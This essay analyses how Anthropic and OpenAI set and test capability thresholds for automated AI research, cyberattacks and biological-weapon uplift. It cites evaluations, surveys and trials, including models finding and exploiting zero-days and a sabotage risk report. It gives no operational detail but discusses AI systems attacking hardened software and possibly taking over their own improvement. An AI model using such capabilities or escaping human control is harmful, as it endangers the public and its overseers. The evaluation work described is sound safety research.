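- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of this, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The normal rate is the rate of progress without significant help from AI. The new pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would have expected without that help and the fastest pace it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.

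"Double" means two years' worth of progress in one year. In the policy's example, compute triples and algorithms improve 3-fold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Double that rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

Doubling the pace of progress is different from making researchers twice as productive. Their experiments may still have to wait for computers, and twice as many ideas may not produce twice as much progress. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework could be read either way, and the company clarified the wording in April 2026.

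OpenAI's Critical level requires roughly a fivefold speed-up in AI research and Anthropic's threshold a twofold one, although they use different baselines. OpenAI's level calls for a halt, while Anthropic's threshold mostly calls for plans and reports. This fits the principle that heavier duties need stronger evidence, but it also means AI research could become three or four times faster without either rule requiring a halt.

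### When the tests stopped ruling it out

Anthropic first used a simpler test for its 2025 thresholds. If a model could not autonomously perform a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered this "sufficient to rule out" both thresholds. It therefore treated this ability as a necessary marker. The assumption was reasonable, since a system that cannot do a day's programming can hardly replace a researcher. Anthropic did not presume that a model that passed could replace a researcher, but it then had to begin testing for the full thresholds.

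By February 2026, leading models had become too capable for such tests to be of much use. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but said confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, although its policy did not yet require a full safety case.

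METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the evidence for the February report. Because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding.

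Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

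METR also criticised the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which all 16 employees could have chosen while believing the chance was 40%. If missing the capability would be 20 times as bad as applying needless safeguards, as in the earlier example, a company should apply safeguards when the probability is above 4.8%. Even if every employee had chosen the lowest option, the survey would not have shown that the probability was below that.

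The survey may also have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, though it had only summaries of them. METR also doubted that employees could make such estimates accurately, because of its experience measuring how AI affects programmers' productivity.

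METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of use were good evidence, but such evidence doesn't exist yet when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

METR also objected that full automation is not necessary for the danger. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's current threshold covers this case through its second route, which measures the pace of progress, but a survey about replacing employees does not cover it.

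Outside testers soon reached the limits of their own tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects, partly because the model had made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered.

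When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran only a few tests of its own. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

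### Measuring shares of real work

Companies have responded by measuring how much of their own research AI already does. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

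This is better evidence than a benchmark in some respects. The tasks are real and include the messiness that tests leave out, and the measure is far from saturated. The rapid rise is also hard to explain unless the agents, or the way staff use them, improved considerably.

But researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they keep back tasks they expect an agent to fail, the 46% figure overstates what agents could do across all such work. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rate could stay flat while capability rises. A system that can finish half of all three-hour tasks might still be unable to run a three-month project or choose which project is worth running.

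In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate covers the company's work more broadly than a success rate on delegated tasks, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so their mistakes or biases could affect the result. The estimate also depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and it doesn't directly measure how well Claude did the work.

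The two percentages are not comparable, and neither converts directly into faster progress. Suppose a researcher's job consisted of equally long tasks, and AI did 46% of them without taking up any of the researcher's time. The researcher would finish in 54% of the time, which is about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). With a share of 26%, the researcher would be about 1.4 times as fast. Real gains could be smaller because people have to supervise the AI and wait for slow experiments. They could also be larger because AI can run many experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

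AI's share of the work is therefore neither a necessary nor a sufficient marker for Anthropic's threshold. Progress could double while people still led most projects, if AI made all of them much faster. AI could also lead most projects without doubling progress, if a shortage of computers slowed the work. These measures are most useful for showing a trend, and they can give a warning before faster research produces better models. But a company can collect them only once its staff are using a model, so they can't replace tests done before internal use.

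### A threshold met by expectation

The pace of progress is closer to what Anthropic's threshold describes, but it is also hard to measure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report found an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean effective compute growing about 76-fold in a year, compared with the 81-fold growth needed to reach the threshold. No one can measure AI progress accurately enough to distinguish between the two.

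METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Under the old "cannot rule out" standard, this much doubt would probably have triggered the duty.

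METR also studied Anthropic's research from the inside. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

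The public can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 includes both a modest acceleration and one well beyond the threshold, so the finding depends heavily on judgement even for people who have seen all the evidence.

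On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, as quoted by Zinner, based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows a finding based on either the expected pace of progress or what a particular model can do.

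Allowing expectations to count makes the rule more precautionary, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But relying on expectations leaves outsiders with even less to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR was not free to discuss the company's forecasts.

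The declaration somewhat supports the argument about incentives. A company that had to stop work at this threshold might have waited for the measured factor to pass two, or disputed the baseline. Anthropic faced milder consequences and declared early. But it did so in a document for investors, where it presumably had legal reasons to disclose risks. This one case is therefore not strong evidence that the new policy makes companies more candid.

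The policy is less clear about what the declaration requires. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include the security research and record-keeping described above, systematic checks of how its models behave, and externally reviewed reports on all of this. But the detailed rule on outside review applies to a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The policy does not specify whether an expectation about future models is enough to trigger this rule. METR has already reviewed part of the August report, so Anthropic may allow such reviews whether or not the rule applies.

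Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would probably struggle to find such evidence about competitors while OpenAI is reporting rapid progress. Crossing the capability threshold is therefore necessary but not sufficient to trigger the delay.

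Anthropic has since gone further than the threshold alone requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down. He proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Pausing general release would not be enough to prevent this, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

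## Cybersecurity thresholds: from passing tests to demonstrated attacks

Hacking ability is easier to test than the ability to automate research, because a tester can give a model an isolated copy of a real program and see whether the model breaks in. OpenAI at first judged its models' hacking ability mostly by simplified tests, but by September 2026 it was also judging it by their attacks on real software.

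Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations.

### Three tests and two verdicts

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes three tests for this capability:

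- Competition challenges: the model has to recover a hidden piece of text by breaking into or taking apart a program. OpenAI uses challenges that need professional-level skill.
- CVE-Bench: the model attacks web applications that have real flaws, without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each and reported the success rate on single attempts.
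- Cyber Range: the model has to complete a multi-stage attack on an emulated network. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

OpenAI said excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. In December 2025 it rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI treated it as High, though it said it could not be certain the model had the capability.

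| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (rated below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition challenges | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Emulated network, 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% |

OpenAI did not give numerical thresholds for these results, but it said in December that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the CVE-Bench threshold. If the two scores are comparable, that threshold is above 87% and no higher than 90%. The three-point gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. If errors were random, two equally reliable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. Chance would matter less if the same few challenges caused most of the errors.

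The network results show a larger improvement, but OpenAI had added four scenarios to the test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the 11 older scenarios and two of the new ones, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of the older scenarios and none of the new ones. The additions widened the gap between the models from 18 to 27 percentage points but lowered both scores, so they did not make a fixed pass mark easier to reach. One of GPT-5.2-Codex's eight passes came from an unintended route that OpenAI has since closed.

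The change also makes it misleading to compare the published percentages. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed 80% of the expanded set, as High, but not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which passed 82% of the older set.

Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' offensive cyber skills, found mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), did slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%), and was about equal at evading detection. It solved none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios.

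The improvement on the emulated network still looks real. GPT-5.3-Codex reverse-engineered and exploited a server program in a scenario that earlier models had solved only when OpenAI gave them key memory addresses. Treating the model as High was a reasonable precaution. The December decision is harder to defend, because if a score of 90% on CVE-Bench doesn't rule out High capability, a score of 87% is poor evidence against it.

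### Is passing all three tests necessary?

The limitations OpenAI lists for its tests support only the "not sufficient" half of its phrase. Competition challenges follow prewritten attack paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the emulated network has no active defenders. A model could do well on all three and still fail against a hardened target. But these limitations give no reason to think that every model with High capability would pass the tests.

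For that, OpenAI relies on a separate argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Each past incident of severe harm that OpenAI analysed required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery.
2. A model with High capability must therefore have all three skills.
3. Each test measures one of the skills, so a model that fails a test lacks that skill.

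The second step does not account for people and models dividing the work. A criminal group with experienced operators may lack only new exploits. A model that supplied those exploits would remove a bottleneck, and thereby meet OpenAI's definition of High capability, even if it could not run an attack itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published eight days before the addendum, uses a different definition that includes models able to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which a model can do without having every skill.

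The third step has a problem too, because a model that was very good at attacking browsers and operating systems might do badly on CVE-Bench, which tests only web applications. This narrow coverage stops a pass from being sufficient and also makes it less likely to be necessary. The pass mark is also demanding. OpenAI justifies this by saying that a consistent pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale operations, but that does not apply to an attacker with a private copy of the software.

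The argument is much stronger for a model that carries out a severe attack alone, because no human could make up for a skill it lacks. Even so, requiring a model to pass all three tests makes a false negative more likely than requiring it to pass one.

### Why the safeguards followed anyway

OpenAI called its pass marks "canary thresholds", which suggests an early warning. OpenAI could rule out High capability unless a model passed all of them. It decided that being unable to rule it out was enough reason to apply the High safeguards. Passing them all was therefore sufficient for the safeguards, although OpenAI considered it necessary but not sufficient for the capability itself.

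This is consistent because OpenAI acted on the possibility that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability and did not conclude from the passed tests that it did. The safeguards were also light enough to justify acting on weak evidence. They included closer monitoring, sending some risky requests to a less capable model, and asking frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

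A model reaches OpenAI's next level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws, called zero-days, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits of all severity levels for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

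On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later and initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

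The September finding was a much stronger claim about the model than the August one, but OpenAI had already begun to apply stricter safeguards while it was unsure. The stronger evidence mainly affected whether OpenAI could later relax them. After August, better test results might have cleared Astra, but that became very unlikely once the model had broken into real systems.

### A perfect score on ExploitBench

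Part of OpenAI's evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley (2026) built the benchmark from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working exploit.

Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success. As Anthropic explains, showing that a flaw is reachable does not show that an attacker could use it to cause harm. ExploitBench therefore grades 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Automatic checks use random secret values, so a model cannot pass just by claiming success.

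Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in May 2026. Most could trigger crashes, but only GPT-5.5 ran code of its choice, on one flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did so on all 41. OpenAI counted the best of five attempts at each flaw, so some attempts may have failed.

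OpenAI warned that contamination might have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Recalling a published flaw would still help someone attack an outdated browser, but it is weaker evidence that Astra can exploit a flaw it has never seen.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a newer version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account that reproduces OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. On the original set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Contamination probably doesn't explain all of Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0%, because OpenAI may have scored the two sets differently and the newer flaws may be harder. But the lower figure is the better guide to how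 Astra would do on unfamiliar flaws.

Neither score alone could establish Critical capability. Both tests start from known flaws in one piece of software, whereas the first Critical condition requires a model to find unknown flaws in many systems. During the newer test, however, Astra found and used two zero-days. This was direct evidence for part of that condition, although the test was not designed to measure it.

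### Doing the thing the threshold describes

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real products in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Opening a single web page file in the browser then let Astra run commands on the computer. In a separate trial, Astra took 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

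These results are stronger evidence of capability than a benchmark score because they require much less inference. A score is evidence of a capability only to the extent that the test tasks resemble the real activity. Here the model carried out the real activity, except that no defenders were trying to stop it. Memory is also a poor explanation for the results because, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a model cannot have learned of a flaw from its training data if nobody knew the flaw existed.

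A demonstration of this kind has very few false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of capable models would complete it, but only one in 1,000 models without the capability would appear to. A success would then have a likelihood ratio of 500 and raise the probability that a model has the capability from 5% to 96%. A pass on the invented test used earlier raised it from 5% to only 20%.

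A failed demonstration is much less informative than a successful one. With the same numbers, it would lower the probability only from 5% to 2.6%. If OpenAI had stopped the browser trial after a day, it would have seen no working attack. A successful demonstration is therefore close to a sufficient marker but far from a necessary one.

### From two systems to "many"

The first Critical condition requires working exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system, but does not say how many systems its experts had Astra attack. That number matters because two successes against two systems would be better evidence for "many" than two against 20. It would not matter if the claim were only that Astra can sometimes break into a hardened system.

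Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript software and a modern mobile device. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the browser case, Irregular had switched off one of the main protections.

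These findings are in tension with OpenAI's but do not clearly contradict them. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI has withheld the product names and configurations to protect users. OpenAI also gave Astra 41 hours in total on the browser, while Irregular may have allowed less time or fewer assistants for each challenge.

The evidence for the second Critical condition, new kinds of attack on hardened targets, is weaker. Astra completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of Irregular's scenarios of this type in February. However, Astra's average success rate was 59%. Attacks on real organisations also usually depend on evading detection, and Astra was about as good at this as GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%).

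OpenAI is therefore generalising from a few systems to many. This is plausible because the browser and the operating system are very different targets, and Irregular found zero-days in several other kinds of product. It is still a judgement, and OpenAI has not said what number would count as "many". The remaining doubt makes little difference to the case for safeguards, since a high probability of Critical capability is more than enough to justify them.

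### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

Anthropic had restricted a model over similar capabilities five months earlier, but did not rely on a capability threshold. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that this decision "does not stem from" requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The card assesses risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research under that policy, but treats cybersecurity separately.

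Crossing a threshold was therefore not necessary for Anthropic to act. That freedom was useful here, but it also meant that the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model and that outsiders could not have used the policy to predict the decision.

Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in Anthropic's version of Cybench, a set of competition problems, on all ten attempts. Anthropic could learn little from older tests like this one, so it turned to real software. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed when they published, so outsiders could check few of the details. They also published cryptographic hashes of some unreleased reports, which will let others confirm later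 that Anthropic had not altered them.

In a test on known flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out some of the browser's usual protections.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, there is a good case that Mythos Preview met the first of OpenAI's Critical conditions. Its results covered more systems than OpenAI's two laboratory trials. Outside testers were more cautious about whether it could carry out complete attacks. The testers Anthropic cites concluded that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step attacks, but the institute could not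 determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

### How large was the advance?

A demonstration can show that a new model has a capability without showing that older models lacked it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) looked at this question by separating the skill of finding flaws from the skill of exploiting them.

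For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend. Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal, partly because several older benchmarks were close to saturation and some results came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

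Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The number recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, offers a useful comparison because its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws in it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, but the result fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

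OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, so a zero-day exploit counts towards it even if an older model could have produced the same one. If a threshold depends on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, the developer also has to run older models on the same targets with the same budget. Without that comparison, the developer could mistake the effect of a larger budget for a new capability, or fail to notice that a model it had already released was dangerous.

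## Biological weapons thresholds: knowledge tests and laboratory trials

Because testers cannot let a volunteer make a real pathogen, they rely on substitutes to assess biological weapons capabilities. These range from multiple-choice questions to weeks of harmless laboratory work. Cyber evaluations can be more direct, since testers can let a model attack a real browser.

The threshold that has mattered most so far concerns people with limited training. Anthropic defined it in 2025 as a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company focuses on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic and compares the help a model gives with what people could do using the tools available in 2023.

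A model can answer questions well without giving this kind of help. The person using it has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and do the laboratory work. That work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes as skills that are hard to put into words and know-how missing from written protocols.

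Anthropic sorts its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations, which correspond closely to necessary and sufficient markers. Rule-in tests have higher bars and usually involve trials with people, so they are slower and harder to run. Most of the company's tests are rule-out tests.

### Question tests

Question tests are the quickest to run and the furthest from the capability. OpenAI used these three, among others, for GPT-5.3-Codex:

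| Test | Task | Expert baseline | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, from the biosecurity group SecureBio | 350 multiple-choice questions, with images | Median 22.1% | Above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 questions about errors in published protocols | Median 42% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions about errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile 36.4% | Similar to GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex |

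The expert score of 22.1% on the virology test is low partly because of strict marking. In the version that Anthropic describes, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one to get any credit. A model can therefore beat the experts and still get most questions wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which is well over twice the expert score, but the model still failed more than two questions in five. A novice would often miss these errors, many of which an expert might spot, so the model's absolute accuracy probably matters as much as its lead over the experts.

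OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other models in the GPT-5 series, although the model scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. In cybersecurity, OpenAI required a model to pass every test to be rated High. The difference seems reasonable because someone can help a beginner without being as good as the median PhD scientist. Beating that scientist is therefore not a necessary marker for helping novices, and a much lower bar would be closer to a necessary one.

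Claude Opus 4's results in May 2025 were mixed. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading of this test unreliable. On two longer virology design tasks, a score below 0.50 would rule the capability out, a score above 0.80 would rule it in, and anything between would call for more evidence. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other.

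Using two marks avoids treating a near miss as proof of safety, but only if the company treats scores between them as inconclusive. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.64, both between the marks, and Anthropic commented that it remained below the rule-in mark. Under the company's own scheme, that was not enough to clear the model, so Anthropic also needed the evidence it had from trials with people.

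Agentic tests come a little closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models tasks that combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on them. In a separate demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. If such robots became easy to get, a lack of manual skill would be less of a barrier to misuse. For now, the demonstration mainly shows that a model can plan a benign procedure well enough for a machine to carry it out.

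Many of these tests are no longer useful for ruling anything out. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though some hard ones still separate models. Recent gains are concentrated in those harder tasks, which researchers expect to be more relevant to real risks.

### Giving novices the same questions

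When Anthropic scores a model against experts, it sometimes treats the model as a stand-in for a novice who has the model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 real novices on problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from the first half of 2025.

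Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where the two groups could be compared. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so a model's own score can overstate what a novice can achieve with it.

Participants in the trial knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large, and the result makes it hard to argue that novices cannot use these models at all.

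### Written plans

In a written-plan trial, participants try to set out the whole route to a weapon, and experts grade the plans. This tests whether a model can help someone connect many steps, but the participants don't have to carry them out.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early trials, one from 2024 with 15 teams and another by Anthropic with 30 experts. Neither found a significant effect. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had a different result. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Some had only the internet, and others also had a model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

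| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Before interpreting the scores, Anthropic had determined in its threat analysis that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result close enough to the 2.8 threshold that it could not rule the capability out.

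The small group sizes support that judgement. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If they are standard errors, the interval is wider.

But the trial could hardly have ruled the capability in. With the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of 4, below the upper threshold of 5. Anthropic also allowed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 to count, but if that means the difference between the two groups' scores, the maximum was 0.75. A ratio depends heavily on how well people do without help, so a fixed threshold can be out of reach in one trial and easy to cross in another.

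In 2026 Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The newer Opus model's worse result probably reflects the noise in groups of about ten people, although the two trials also ran under somewhat different conditions.

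Results also depend on what the comparison group may use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model helped novices write a plan more than Kimi K3, another AI model, did. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection is only beginning laboratory trials. Reflection chose this comparison to measure how much risk its own release would add. That is sensible for a single release, but each model in a series could add little risk over the last while the series adds a great deal. Anthropic avoids this problem by using a fixed 2023 baseline.

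### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger AI Safety Level 3 safeguards but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Besides the written-plan trial, Anthropic had a report from Deloitte's biosecurity experts, who found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

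The safeguards had two parts. Classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic aimed mainly to stop people from getting help with a long sequence of steps, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

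### Laboratory trials

The best evidence would come from trials in which novices do laboratory work, but until recently such trials were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and saw no sign that its model helped. All the participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. This suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts assume. With so few people and such simple tasks, however, the trial provides only weak evidence.

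Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial for the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

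| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Typical task, estimated from all results | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

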